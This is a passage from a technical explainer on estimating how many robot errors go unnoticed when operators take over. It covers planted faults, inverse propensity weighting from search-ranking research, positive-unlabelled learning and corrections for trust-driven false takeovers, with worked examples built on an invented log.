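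Estimating detection rates may take a lot of data. Suppose that operators catch 70% of transport errors when they supervise one robot and 30% when they supervise four, and that 5% of windows are bad. In 400 windows with one robot and 400 with four, they would take over about 14 and 6 times. The estimated ratio of detection rates is 0.43, but with so few takeovers, the 95% range runs from about 0.16 to 1.1, so the engineer couldn't be confident that supervising four robots made any difference.

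Each takeover also changes the rest of the run. Robots under closer supervision spend less time in situations caused by their own mistakes, so the later parts of their runs can't be compared with those of less closely supervised robots. Counting only the first takeover opportunity in each run would avoid this but require even more data.

Recording where operators look gives more information per window. An eye tracker can estimate how often they watch each phase and mark individual silent windows that nobody saw. A cheaper option is to log which robot's video is on the screen. This gives an upper limit on how often operators watch, since they can have a video open and look elsewhere.

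Some robot learning methods already use attention in this way. Taylor Kessler Faulkner and colleagues developed attention-modified policy shaping, in which a robot learning from a person's feedback accounts for whether the person is paying attention.

Gaze records alone would still overstate the detection rate. If operators watch 30% of transport windows but act on only two thirds of the errors they see, the detection rate is 20%. For every 12 takeovers, an engineer who used the gaze figure would estimate 40 bad windows, when the better estimate would be 60.

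### Planting faults

Researchers can measure the detection rate directly by creating faults and counting how many the operator catches. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons and other banned objects into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

A robot version could make the arm take a slightly wide path through empty space or pause at the wrong moment, then return to normal if the operator didn't react within ten seconds. Faults that could cause damage might appear only in a remote operator's video. This too is an inference, since baggage screening measures how well people spot threats and doesn't train a robot.

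Suppose that the engineer with the invented log plants 50 faults in routine transport, at random times and in conditions otherwise like those in the log. The operator takes over in 15 of them. The detection rate is 15/50, or 0.30, and the usual approximation for its 95% range is:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) = 0.30 ± 0.13

The detection rate therefore lies between about 0.17 and 0.43. Dividing the 12 real takeovers by this rate gives an estimate of 40 bad transport windows, with a range from 28 to 70. Of these, between 16 and 58 were silent. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the detection rate. Chance also affects how many real errors the operator caught, and including that widens the range for all bad transport windows to roughly 21 to 75.

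The estimate is more precise where the operator watches closely. If the operator caught 45 of 50 faults planted during insertion, the detection rate would be 90%, and the engineer would estimate from the 54 real takeovers that there were between 55 and 66 bad windows, again allowing only for uncertainty about the rate. If the operator caught none of the 50, the engineer would know only that the rate was probably below 6% and could not put a useful upper limit on the number of bad windows.

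Planting 200 faults in transport instead of 50 would narrow the range there from 28–70 to about 33–51, if the operator caught the same share. But even 50 planted faults outnumber the 40 real transport errors in the log. An operator who sees the robot fail twice as often as usual may start to watch it more closely, and the measured rate would then be higher than the rate in ordinary operation. Spreading the planted faults over several weeks would reduce this problem, though the operator's habits might change in that time. The engineer would also have to remove the planted faults from the training data, because the 35 that the operator missed would otherwise count as approved behaviour.

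Planted faults measure how often operators both look at a fault and respond to it. That is enough to estimate the number of hidden errors, but to find out why operators miss them, the engineer would have to combine planted faults with gaze records. If operators watched 60% of the planted faults and caught 30% of all planted faults, they responded to half of those they watched, and getting them to watch more would solve only part of the problem.

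The measured rate applies only to real errors that are as noticeable as the planted ones and that operators are as willing to correct. In the tunnel study, few participants corrected the robot's wrong choice of route, so a test with stuck robots would probably have overstated how often participants caught bad routes. On the workbench, if the operator catches 30% of the planted swings because they are wide and obvious, but only 15% of the real ones, the 12 takeovers imply 80 bad transport windows, which is outside the range estimated from the planted faults.

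## Reweighting takeovers and silent steps

The operator in the invented log catches 30% of the errors in routine transport, so each of the 12 takeovers there stands for about 3.3 errors. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, counts each observed event as one divided by its probability of being observed. In 2016, Joachims and colleagues used it to train a search engine on biased click feedback and proved when it gives the right answer. It works only for a loss that adds up over the kind of event that people reveal, which limits the uses of a robot log it suits.

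### The proof for search results

Joachims and colleagues calculated a ranking's loss by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower loss is better because it means those results are nearer the top. If the relevant results are in second and fifth place, the loss is 7.

Suppose that an engineer wants to know the loss of a new ranking but has only the clicks that users made on an old one. For each result, let:

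- k be its position in the new ranking
- r be 1 if the result is relevant and 0 if it isn't
- o be 1 if the user looked at it in the old ranking and 0 if they didn't
- p be the propensity, the chance that o is 1

A user clicks on a result if they look at it and it is relevant, so o × r is 1 for clicked results and 0 for all others. The engineer estimates the loss by adding up k/p over the clicked results. The average of this estimate follows in four steps:

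1. Written over all results, the estimate is the sum of o × r × k/p.
2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Only o varies by chance, so the average estimate is the sum of (average of o) × r × k/p.
3. The average of o is p, which gives the sum of p × r × k/p.
4. The two p's cancel and leave the sum of r × k, which is the true loss.

For example, suppose users had a 25% chance of looking at a relevant result, and the new ranking puts it fifth. In 100 searches, about 25 users look at it and click. Each click adds 5/0.25, or 20, to the estimate. The total is 500, or 5 per search, which is the result's position in the new ranking.

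The proof requires every relevant result to have some chance of being seen, because p can't cancel if it is zero. The propensity must depend only on things the engineer can observe, such as the result's old position. Clicks must also indicate relevance correctly, though Joachims and colleagues showed that a limited kind of random misclicking doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

This requirement doesn't apply to irrelevant results. Their r is 0, so they add nothing to the true loss or to the estimate, whether or not anyone saw them. The engineer doesn't have to decide what a missing click means, because an unclicked result adds zero to the estimate whatever the reason. The extra weight on clicked results makes up for the relevant ones that nobody saw.

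Unlike most click models, inverse propensity weighting corrects each click separately, so it also works for searches that occur only once.

### Simulations and a live test

A result's position in a list changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so Joachims and colleagues trained their ranker, Propensity SVM-Rank, on a smoother penalty. For each click, they add a penalty for every other candidate that scores higher than the clicked result or almost as high, then multiply the total by 1/p. The naive version gives every click the same weight but is otherwise identical.

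They first tested both versions on simulated clicks, using a Yahoo collection of searches with results rated by people. The simulated users looked at a result with a probability of one divided by its position, so they saw the tenth result 10% of the time. About a third of their clicks were on irrelevant results.

As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker came close to one trained on the complete human ratings, while the naive ranker hardly improved. More data reduces random error, but not a bias that affects every batch of clicks in the same way. But with few clicks, the naive ranker did better, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks could distort the weighted one.

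The researchers also tested the ranker with wrong propensities. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could be harmful. These simulations favour the method somewhat, since the simulated users behaved as the correction assumes.

The researchers ran the live test on the same search engine for scientific articles that they had used for their swap experiment. They trained both rankers on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. They then compared rankers by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list to see which supplied more of the clicked results.

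| Opponent of the weighted ranker | Searches won | Searches lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's existing hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The naive ranker | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The comparison with the naive ranker is more informative because the two rankers learned from the same clicks and differed only in the weights. That comparison covers 257 searches on one specialised search engine.

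### Counting the bad steps

Counting bad windows in a robot log meets the same requirements, because the sum is over bad windows and takeovers reveal them. The propensity is the detection rate, so dividing takeovers by the rate measured with planted faults was already a form of inverse propensity weighting. The division gives the true counts of 40 in transport (12/0.3) and 60 in insertion (54/0.9). Applying the proof to takeovers is an inference from the search method.

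The detection rate has to be accurate for each phase. The operator watches 42% of all windows, and an engineer who used 42% as the detection rate in both phases would estimate 157 bad windows instead of the actual 100. The true detection rate over the whole log is 66%, because most errors happen during insertion, where the operator watches closely. Using 66% in both phases gives the right total but assigns too many of the errors to insertion.

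| Detection rate used | Bad transport windows | Bad insertion windows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in transport, 90% in insertion | 40.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| 42% in both | 28.6 | 128.6 | 157.1 |
| 66% in both | 18.2 | 81.8 | 100.0 |

Even with the right rates, the estimate is correct only on average. If b is the share of windows that are bad, each window adds 1/p to the count with probability p × b, and otherwise adds nothing. The variance of each window's contribution is therefore b/p − b². The total variance is about 131 over 800 transport windows and about 49 over 200 insertion windows, so the estimates, with their standard deviations, are 40 ± 11.5 and 60 ± 7.

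These figures include chance variation in how often the robot errs. If it made exactly 40 errors in transport and 60 in insertion every time, the standard deviations would be 9.7 and 2.6. So most of the uncertainty in transport comes from the operator's low detection rate, while most of the uncertainty in insertion comes from variation in the number of robot errors.

### Clipping large weights

Very low detection rates make the weights unstable. If the operator caught only 2% of errors in some part of the task, one takeover would count as 50 bad windows, and the estimate would depend on whether that single takeover happened.

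Clipping limits this by setting a minimum propensity. If the minimum is 0.5, each transport takeover counts as 2 errors instead of 3.3. The estimate's standard deviation falls from 11.5 to 6.9, but its average also falls, from 40 to 24. In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, clipping improved the weighted ranker when clicks were scarce.

Whether clipping helps depends on the size of the log. For the transport windows in the invented log, the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random variation, is 11.5 without clipping and 17.4 with it, so clipping makes the estimate worse. In a log a tenth of the size, with 80 transport windows and about 4 errors, the root-mean-square error would be 3.6 without clipping and 2.7 with it. An engineer should therefore lower the minimum as the log grows.

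### Why copying silent steps needs something else

The proof doesn't cover behaviour cloning on silent steps. The engineer wants the policy to copy the robot's good actions, so the loss should sum over good windows. But an operator whose only signal is a takeover marks only bad windows. The probability p that a good window is revealed as good is therefore zero, and the proof requires p to be above zero.

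Weighting the silent windows by one divided by the chance that the operator was watching doesn't solve this. An unwatched silent window looks the same in the log as a watched one, so the engineer would give extra weight to windows that nobody judged.

The engineer can still estimate the loss over good windows by subtracting the loss over bad windows from the loss over all windows. She can calculate the loss over all windows from the log and estimate the loss over bad windows by weighting each takeover by 1/p. Each silent window then has a weight of 1, and each takeover window has a weight of 1 − 1/p, which is negative.

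Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, derived the general form of this estimator for recommender systems. They needed a loss over both relevant and irrelevant items, although clicks reveal only relevant ones. Rewritten for robots, with Y equal to 1 for a takeover and 0 for silence, the loss for each window is:

(Y/p) × loss if bad + (1 − Y/p) × loss if good

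Here "loss if bad" is the penalty that the model's output deserves if the window is bad, and "loss if good" is the penalty it deserves if the window is good. Suppose that a window is bad with probability b. The operator takes over with probability p × b, so the average of Y/p is b. The average of the whole expression is then:

b × loss if bad + (1 − b) × loss if good

This is the loss the engineer would calculate if they knew how likely each window was to be bad. The weights in the invented log are as follows.

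| Window | Weight on "loss if bad" | Weight on "loss if good" |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, in either phase | 0 | 1 |
| Takeover in transport | 3.33 | −2.33 |
| Takeover in insertion | 1.11 | −0.11 |

The negative weights correct for the total effect of the errors hidden among the silent windows, without identifying which windows were bad. Each transport takeover stands for 3.33 errors, one at the takeover itself and 2.33 in silent windows that the formula has counted as good. Across the 12 takeovers, the weights remove 28 windows from the 788 silent ones and leave 760, the true number of good transport windows. In insertion, they remove 6 from 146 and leave 140.

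### How the estimator performed on recommendations

Saito and colleagues also used the ideal loss to examine older methods. They showed that Hu, Koren and Volinsky's confidence weighting, which multiplies every positive example by the same constant, can be unbiased in general only if every user has certainly seen every item. Exposure matrix factorisation, a later method, gives more weight to items that a user has probably seen, so it neglects rare items, which few users see.

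The researchers tested the new estimator on simulated clicks based on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. It beat a naive model at every level of exposure bias, but by less when the bias was severe, because the weights became large and the estimates became noisy.

The second test used Yahoo's song ratings. Users had chosen which songs to rate in the training data, but the test data contained ratings of randomly selected songs, so it didn't favour songs people already knew. On a measure that rewards putting relevant songs near the top of a list of five, a clipped version of the estimator scored 20.4% higher than exposure matrix factorisation. For the less popular half of the songs, it scored 11.8% higher than the best alternative. Exposure matrix factorisation did better at choosing a single top song from that half.

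Saito and colleagues had no direct measurement of which songs users had seen, so they estimated each song's propensity from the square root of its relative popularity. Popularity depends on both how many people see a song and how many like it. The method can therefore help even when the propensities are crude, though they suggest that the crude estimates may explain the weaker result for single songs.

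### Negative weights at the bend

In the earlier example, the robot always swung 10 mm too wide at a bend. The operator missed 28 of these swings and corrected 12, and Intervention Weighted Regression left an error of about 1.4 mm.

Saito and colleagues' formula would remove the error completely in this example. The 28 silent windows each pull the policy towards the wide path with a weight of 1. Each of the 12 takeover windows contains the robot's swing, which gets a weight of −2.33, and the operator's correction, which gets a weight of 3.33. The 12 swings total −28 and cancel the pull of the silent windows, so the corrections alone determine the path. The formula comes from recommender research, and its use here to train a robot policy is an inference.

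The cancellation depends on the detection rate. If the true rate is 0.3 and the engineer uses a different one, the remaining error is:

10 mm × (1 − 0.3 / rate used)

The 50 planted faults left a range of about 0.17 to 0.43 for this rate.

| Detection rate used | Error left at the bend |
|---|---|
| 100%, which treats silence as approval | 7 mm too wide |
| 43% | 3 mm too wide |
| 30%, the true rate | None |
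| 17% | 7.6 mm too far the other way |

Overestimating the detection rate leaves part of the original error but is never worse than treating silence as approval, while underestimating it makes the policy overshoot without limit. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, derived the same factor for the general case, as one minus the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one. An engineer unsure of the detection rate would do better to overestimate it, as clipping does.

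A flexible model can also prevent the cancellation. If a neural network learns to distinguish the 12 takeover windows from the 28 silent ones by an irrelevant detail, such as the lighting, it can fit a separate path to each group. In the silent windows, it copies the 10 mm swing. In the takeover windows, the negative weight lowers the loss as the policy moves away from the robot's path, and the loss is lowest 23 mm from the correct path, on the side opposite the swing. The policy is then wrong in all 40 windows, even though its average path is still correct.

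A common safeguard against negative weights, which keeps the estimated loss over good windows at or above zero, would limit this problem. Testing the policy on runs it didn't train on would help reveal it.

### Treating silence as unlabelled

Saito and colleagues took their formula partly from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on some confirmed cases of a class and other cases whose class is unknown. In a robot log, the takeovers are the confirmed cases, so the "positive" class is the bad windows. Silent windows stay unlabelled until other evidence shows whether they are good or bad.

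Elkan and Noto (2008) described the simplest version in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Their example was a database of proteins involved in moving substances and signals across cell membranes. Every protein in the database belonged there, but so did some that biologists hadn't yet added.

One method assumes that every positive case has the same chance c of being labelled. A model trained to separate labelled cases from all the others learns the probability that a case is labelled, and dividing this by c gives the probability that the case is positive. On a robot, the model would predict the probability of a takeover, which is then divided by the detection rate, c.

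Elkan and Noto also showed how to avoid negative weights. They count each unlabelled case as partly positive and partly negative. If g is the predicted chance of a label, the positive part is:

((1 − c)/c) × (g/(1 − g))

In the invented log, c is 0.3 and g is 0.015 during transport, while c is 0.9 and g is 0.27 during insertion. Each silent window in either phase then counts as about 4% bad and 96% good, which matches the true shares.

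These weights are only as informative as the model that predicts takeovers. If the model's inputs identify the bend, g is 0.3 there, because 12 of the 40 windows contain takeovers. The formula then counts every silent window at the bend as entirely bad, and the policy learns from the corrections alone. If the model's only input is the phase of the task, the silent swings keep 96% of their weight as good examples and the policy still swings about 6.9 mm too wide.

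Elkan and Noto proposed estimating c by averaging g over the labelled cases. In a demonstration with artificial data, 20 labelled cases gave an estimate of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. The method works when the features of the labelled cases are enough to make it almost certain that those cases are positive. It would fail on the invented log if the model's only input were the phase, because most windows in both phases are good. The average of g over the 66 takeovers is about 0.22, which would imply 295 bad windows.

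A single c is also the wrong assumption for this log. Bekker and colleagues describe a similar case in medical records, which contain a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor. That depends on how severe the symptoms were and on the patient's social and economic circumstances, so they let the chance of a label depend on the features of each case. Their estimator is the same as Saito and colleagues' formula. They count each labelled case as positive with weight 1/p and add a copy of it that counts as negative with weight 1 − 1/p.

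They tested the idea on eight datasets, including news articles, patient records and mushrooms, after hiding some of the positive labels. The chance of keeping a label varied between 20% and 80%. Their method learned these chances together with the classifier, and on average it ranked significantly better than two methods that assume a constant c.

Even treating every unlabelled case as negative sometimes beat the constant-c methods. These methods are designed to recover the right number of positive cases, so if they label the wrong cases as positive, they add false positives to the cases they miss. The 66% row in the earlier table has the same fault. Its total is right, but it has 82 bad windows in insertion instead of 60.

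In the experiments, the researchers hid the labels themselves and told their method which features affected the chance of a label. An engineer with a real robot log would have to work out what affects the operator's attention. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticises existing approaches for requiring propensity estimates or relying on overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a more general assumption about how cases receive labels.

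Bekker and colleagues also warn against using a model's own predictions to estimate how likely each unlabelled case is to be positive, then training the model on those estimates. A model that calls every case positive would then get a perfect score. On a robot, the equivalent would be an error detector that treats every silent window as a missed error.

Robotics already uses positive-unlabelled learning for perception. *Image-based scene recognition for robot navigation considering traversable plants* (2021) describes training a robot to recognise plants that it can push through. The parts of an image that show places the robot has driven over count as traversable, and the rest stay unlabelled, since the robot may simply not have gone there. The training method follows Elkan and Noto.

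The intervention-learning methods of Peng and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues also leave silent steps unlabelled, but neither uses a detection rate to estimate how many of those steps were bad. Other robot studies may do so, but the combination described here is an inference from research on recommendation and classification.

### Comparing clicked and unclicked results

Joachims and colleagues' loss needs no labels for missing clicks, but the penalty they used in training compares each clicked result with all the others, including relevant results that the user never saw. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* that comparisons between two relevant results add only a constant to the true loss. In training, however, these comparisons distort the ranking and use relevant results that nobody saw as negative examples.

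Their remedy, Propensity Ratio Scoring, gives each pair of a clicked and an unclicked result this weight:

propensity of the unclicked result / propensity of the clicked result

Suppose the chance that a user looks at a result is one divided by its position, and a user clicks the fourth result. The unclicked second result gets a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2, because the user probably saw it and passed over it. The unclicked tenth result gets 0.1/0.25, or 0.4, because the user probably didn't see it.

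Ideally, the weight would use the chance that the user looked at a result given that they didn't click it, but estimating this requires knowing how relevant the result is. Wang and colleagues instead use the overall chance that a user looks at the result's position, which reduces the influence of unseen relevant results but doesn't remove it.

In simulations on three collections of rated searches, the method beat ordinary inverse propensity weighting. When position bias was strong, weighting only the unclicked results worked better than weighting only the clicked ones, which suggests that false negatives can do more harm than uncorrected clicks. The researchers also trained rankers on hundreds of millions of Gmail searches and measured the improvement over a naive ranker.

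| Type of ranker | Improvement with inverse propensity weighting | Improvement with Propensity Ratio Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.11% | 0.39% |
| Decision trees | 3.92% | 4.14% |
| Neural network | 3.91% | 4.11% |

Wang and colleagues say that large search companies consider an improvement of about 0.2% substantial. The two columns differ by about that much. Most of the improvement in the lower two rows comes from a more powerful type of ranker.

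A robot version would learn a score for how bad a window is by comparing takeover windows with silent ones. A takeover in transport paired with a silent insertion window would get a weight of 0.9/0.3, or 3. A takeover in insertion paired with a silent transport window would get about 0.33, and pairs within the same phase would get 1. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, already does something similar by not comparing a takeover with a silent stretch from a more tolerant operator. The graded weights are an inference from search.

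Reweighting would achieve almost nothing on the invented log. Silent windows are bad at nearly the same rate in both phases, so moving weight from one phase to the other can't remove the hidden errors, and bad windows would still make up about 3.8% of the silent examples after weighting. In search, by contrast, the unseen relevant results collect at the bottom of the list, where the weights are low.

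If an eye tracker recorded whether the operator was watching during each window, the 580 unwatched silent windows would get a weight of zero. The remaining 354 would all be good, because this operator takes over whenever they see an error.

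## Correcting for mistaken and biased judgments

The operator in the invented log never misjudges a window they watch. Inverse propensity weighting depends on this, because it corrects for missing judgments but treats every recorded one as correct. Real operators sometimes interrupt a robot that is doing well or watch an error without reacting. Search engines face a similar problem when users click on poor results.

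### Clicks that come from trust

Trust bias is the tendency to click on highly placed results partly because the engine placed them there. It probably helps explain why people in the eye-tracking study clicked on the first result more than the second. Propensity weighting can tolerate mistaken clicks if they are equally common at every position, but trust makes them more common at the top.

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, turned this into a click model. For each position in the list, let:

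- θ be the chance that a user looks at the result there
- h be the chance that a user who looks at a relevant result clicks on it
- f be the chance that a user who looks at an irrelevant result clicks on it anyway

If a result is relevant with probability r, then:

P(click) = θ × (h × r + f × (1 − r))

The position-based model is the special case where h is 1 and f is 0.

They fitted both models to a week of searches from Gmail, Google Drive and a group of very active Gmail users, then tested them on the following week. The trust model predicted clicks better on all three datasets. Its estimates of h hardly changed with position, but its estimates of f were much higher at the top. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) approximates these estimates with a simple rule in which, from first place to fifth, h falls only from 98% to 94%, while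 f falls to a fifth of its starting value.

The trust model also estimated that more users look at the lower results than the position-based model did. In the position-based model, clicks decrease down the list only because fewer users look at the lower results, whereas in the trust model part of the decrease comes from extra clicks at the top. The trust model therefore gives clicks on lower results less weight.

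These estimates depend on a model of relevance. Shuffling the results gives one average click rate per position, which isn't enough to separate θ, h and f. Agarwal and colleagues instead used regression-based expectation-maximisation, the method whose attention estimates differed greatly from those of a swap experiment on Google Drive.

### Why weights alone can't remove trust bias

Their correction multiplies the usual weight of 1/θ by h/(h + f), the chance that a clicked result is relevant, assuming that half of all results are. In a live test on email search, with about 100 million queries per ranker, it raised the click-through rate by 0.33% over a ranker with weights from random swaps. A ranker using the position-based model gained 0.26%, which was not statistically significant. The two gains are too close to show that accounting for trust caused the improvement.

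An invented example shows what any such weight leaves uncorrected. Suppose everyone looks at the first result and 40% of users look at the fifth. Users who look at a relevant result click on it 90% of the time in either position. They click on an irrelevant one 60% of the time in first place and 10% in fifth.

| Result | Clicks per 100 searches in first place | Clicks per 100 searches in fifth place | Fifth-place clicks × 2.5 |
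|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90 | 36 | 90 |
| Irrelevant | 60 | 4 | 10 |

Multiplying the fifth-place clicks by 2.5 makes up for the users who didn't look, so relevant results get equal credit in both positions. An irrelevant result still gets six times as much credit in first place as in fifth. Multiplying by 15 would give irrelevant results equal credit, but a relevant result would then get six times as much credit in fifth place as in first.

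Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no weights can guarantee the right order unless h and f change by the same factor from one position to another. The right weight for a result depends on its relevance, which the engineer is trying to find out. The proof also covers Agarwal and colleagues' correction, because it only multiplies clicks.

### Subtracting false clicks

The solution is to subtract the clicks that an irrelevant result would have received anyway. Let c₊ be the click rate of relevant results at a position, which is θ × h, and let c₋ be the click rate of irrelevant results there, which is θ × f. Then:

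1. P(click) = c₊ × r + c₋ × (1 − r)
2. Collecting the terms in r gives P(click) = c₋ + (c₊ − c₋) × r
3. Solving for r gives r = (P(click) − c₋) / (c₊ − c₋)

The relationship in the second line is affine, meaning that it multiplies a quantity and then adds a constant. Weighting can undo the multiplication but not the addition.

A result with a 50% chance of being relevant would get 75 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 20 in fifth. The formula gives (0.75 − 0.60)/0.30 = 0.5 in first place and (0.20 − 0.04)/0.32 = 0.5 in fifth.

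To correct a single search, the engineer replaces P(click) with 1 for a click and 0 for no click. An unclicked result then gets a value of −c₋/(c₊ − c₋), instead of the zero it got under propensity weighting. This value is −2 in first place and about −0.13 in fifth. A missing click counts heavily against the first result because users click on most results in that position even when they are irrelevant.

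Without false clicks, c₋ is zero and the formula reduces to inverse propensity weighting. If users click on relevant and irrelevant results equally often, the denominator is zero and the clicks contain no information about relevance.

### Tests on simulated clicks

Vardasbi and colleagues tested the affine correction on two collections of about 30,000 searches each, with relevance ratings from experts. They trained a mediocre ranker on 20 searches and simulated up to 8 million clicks on the result lists it produced. The simulated users clicked on either 35% or 65% of the irrelevant results they saw at the top of the list.

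The uncorrected ranker stopped improving after about 300,000 clicks. Propensity weighting did better and Agarwal and colleagues' correction better still, but both remained clearly behind a ranker trained on the true relevance. The affine correction came close to that ranker when position bias was mild, and was still improving after 8 million clicks when the bias was severe.

The affine correction beat the others in every setting with more than a million clicks, but with few clicks it was no better and sometimes slightly worse. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that it removes more bias but introduces more random error. The simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes, so the tests don't show how well it would work with real users.

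The researchers also estimated c₊ and c₋ from the same clicks instead of supplying the true values. Their best version lost little performance, even though it underestimated c₊ − c₋ at most positions. Its estimates of c₋ were accurate, which suggests that c₋ matters more. Only the relative sizes of c₊ − c₋ matter for ranking, as with propensities.

*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) both still use the model as a working assumption, and note that it also covers results too far down the list for anyone to see. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) found that corrections of this general kind can be unbiased only when clicks are an affine function of relevance.

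### False takeovers in the invented log

For takeovers, c₊ becomes the takeover rate in bad windows and c₋ the rate in good ones. Suppose that the operator in the invented log still watches 30% of the routine transport windows. While watching, they now take over in 90% of bad windows and 5% of good ones. The expected number of takeovers is:

0.3 × (0.90 × 40 + 0.05 × 760) = 22.2

More than half of the takeovers, 11.4, are false, meaning they occur in good windows. The operator seldom interrupts a good window, but good windows outnumber bad ones nineteen to one.

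Propensity weighting alone gives 22.2/0.3, or 74 bad windows. Agarwal and colleagues' correction multiplies this by 0.90/0.95 and gives 70, because it assumes that half of all windows are bad. For the affine correction, c₊ is 0.3 × 0.90, or 0.27, and c₋ is 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. The 800 windows would produce 12 takeovers even if the robot never made an error, so the estimate is:

(22.2 − 12) / (0.27 − 0.015) = 40

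An engineer who already knew that there were 40 bad windows could get the same answer by counting each takeover as 1.8 errors. But if a better policy reduced the errors to 20, the operator would take over 17.1 times on average, and this weight would give an estimate of 31 errors, while the affine correction would give 20.

False takeovers distort the estimate much less in insertion, assuming the same error rates for a watching operator. The operator would take over 54.9 times on average, and propensity weighting would give 61 bad windows instead of the true 60. The robot errs often in insertion, so the 6 errors that weighting misses because a watching operator doesn't react offset most of the 7 that it adds for false takeovers.

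The correction is sensitive to the false takeover rate. The following estimates use 5% when the true rate is different.

| True rate of false takeovers while watching | Expected takeovers | Estimated bad windows, assuming 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.6 | 22 |
| 5% | 22.2 | 40 |
| 7% | 26.8 | 58 |

An error of two percentage points therefore changes the estimate by almost half. Using 80% instead of 90% for the bad windows would raise it only to 45. The difference follows from Oosterhuis's formula for the bias of the affine correction, in which the effect of an error in c₋ is proportional to the share of good windows (95% here) and the effect of an error in c₊ is proportional to the share of bad windows (5%).

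Even with the right rates, chance variation in the takeovers gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 18, compared with 11.5 if the operator made no mistakes while watching.

### Training with false takeovers

The correction also fits into Saito and colleagues' formula for training on both classes, with (Y − c₋)/(c₊ − c₋) replacing Y/p. Both this combination and its use on robots are inferences.

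| Transport window | Weight on "loss if bad" | Weight on "loss if good" |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 3.86 | −2.86 |
| Silent | −0.06 | 1.06 |

A silent window now counts slightly more than once as good. This offsets the credit that good windows lose through false takeovers.

False takeovers should do the most harm to methods that penalise the robot's behaviour before a takeover, such as Expert Intervention Learning and RLIF. In the transport example, more than half of the penalties would fall on good behaviour. False takeovers would do less harm to methods that only copy the human's corrections, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that poor corrections are common, and adjusting for false takeovers doesn't fix them.

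*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares missed errors with false takeovers in a method that, like RLIF, gives each takeover a reward of −1. If operators miss a fixed share of errors, the average penalty shrinks by that share, but the method otherwise works as before. A false takeover gives the robot an undeserved penalty and ends the run, so the robot learns nothing about what would have come next. In the paper's tests, the method was very robust to missed errors and somewhat sensitive to extremely high rates of false takeovers.

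If an operator has a 1% chance of a false takeover at each step, about 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one. The reassuring result for missed errors also assumes that operators miss the same share of errors everywhere, unlike the operator in the earlier example of the front and back routes.

### How trust in a robot changes takeovers

Users who trust a search engine click on more poor results, whereas operators who trust a robot take over less often, both when a takeover is needed and when it isn't. Operators who distrust the robot take over more often. The same algebra applies in each case because the correction uses only the two takeover rates, not the reasons behind them.

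*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) shows how distrust produces false takeovers. A robot cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person could step in to move any of the objects themselves. The robot never failed in the main experiments, so in hindsight every intervention was unnecessary.

Many interventions were still reasonable. The team gained 3 points if the robot moved the glass, lost 9 if the robot dropped it and got nothing if the person intervened. Anyone who gave the robot less than a 75% chance of success would therefore have expected to score higher by intervening.

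People intervened less often on the glass when the robot built up trust by moving the bottles first than when it started with the glass. Interventions on the glass were 31% lower among 201 online participants and 71% lower among 20 people with a real robot. The false takeover rate can therefore change with the stakes and with what the operator has already seen, even if the robot's ability stays the same.

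The evidence that people can fail to intervene even while watching comes from driving. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits.

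*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) found that only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. Some of them never put their hands on the wheel. The drivers rated their trust after the incident, so the crash may have affected their answers. Each driver also faced only one hazard, with about three seconds to react after the car in front moved aside.

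Researchers can also mistake silence for approval. *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond to automated evasive manoeuvres, inferred that drivers trusted the system from their general lack of intervention, without measuring trust by questionnaire. It relied on earlier findings that link high trust to slow takeovers and inaction, but drivers can also fail to act because they are surprised or don't know what to do.

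### Operators who differ and change

A search engine averages over many users, so it can estimate one pair of click rates for each position. A robot log may come from a single operator, whose rates could be far from the average. The tunnel study found that novices intervene earlier than experienced operators. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* reports that young male drivers with more trust in other people reacted more slowly in semi-automated driving.

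Suppose three operators each supervise the same 800 transport windows, watch 30% of them, and differ only in how they judge what they see.

| Operator | Takes over in bad windows while watching | Takes over in good windows while watching | Expected takeovers | Estimate with rates of 90% and 5% | Estimate with the operator's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 70% | 1% | 10.7 | −5 | 40 |
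| Typical | 90% | 5% | 22.2 | 40 | 40 |
| Wary | 95% | 10% | 34.2 | 87 | 40 |

With the typical operator's rates, the correction gives an impossible negative number for the trusting operator and more than twice the true number for the wary one. If the two operators had supervised different policies, the engineer would be wrong about which policy was better.

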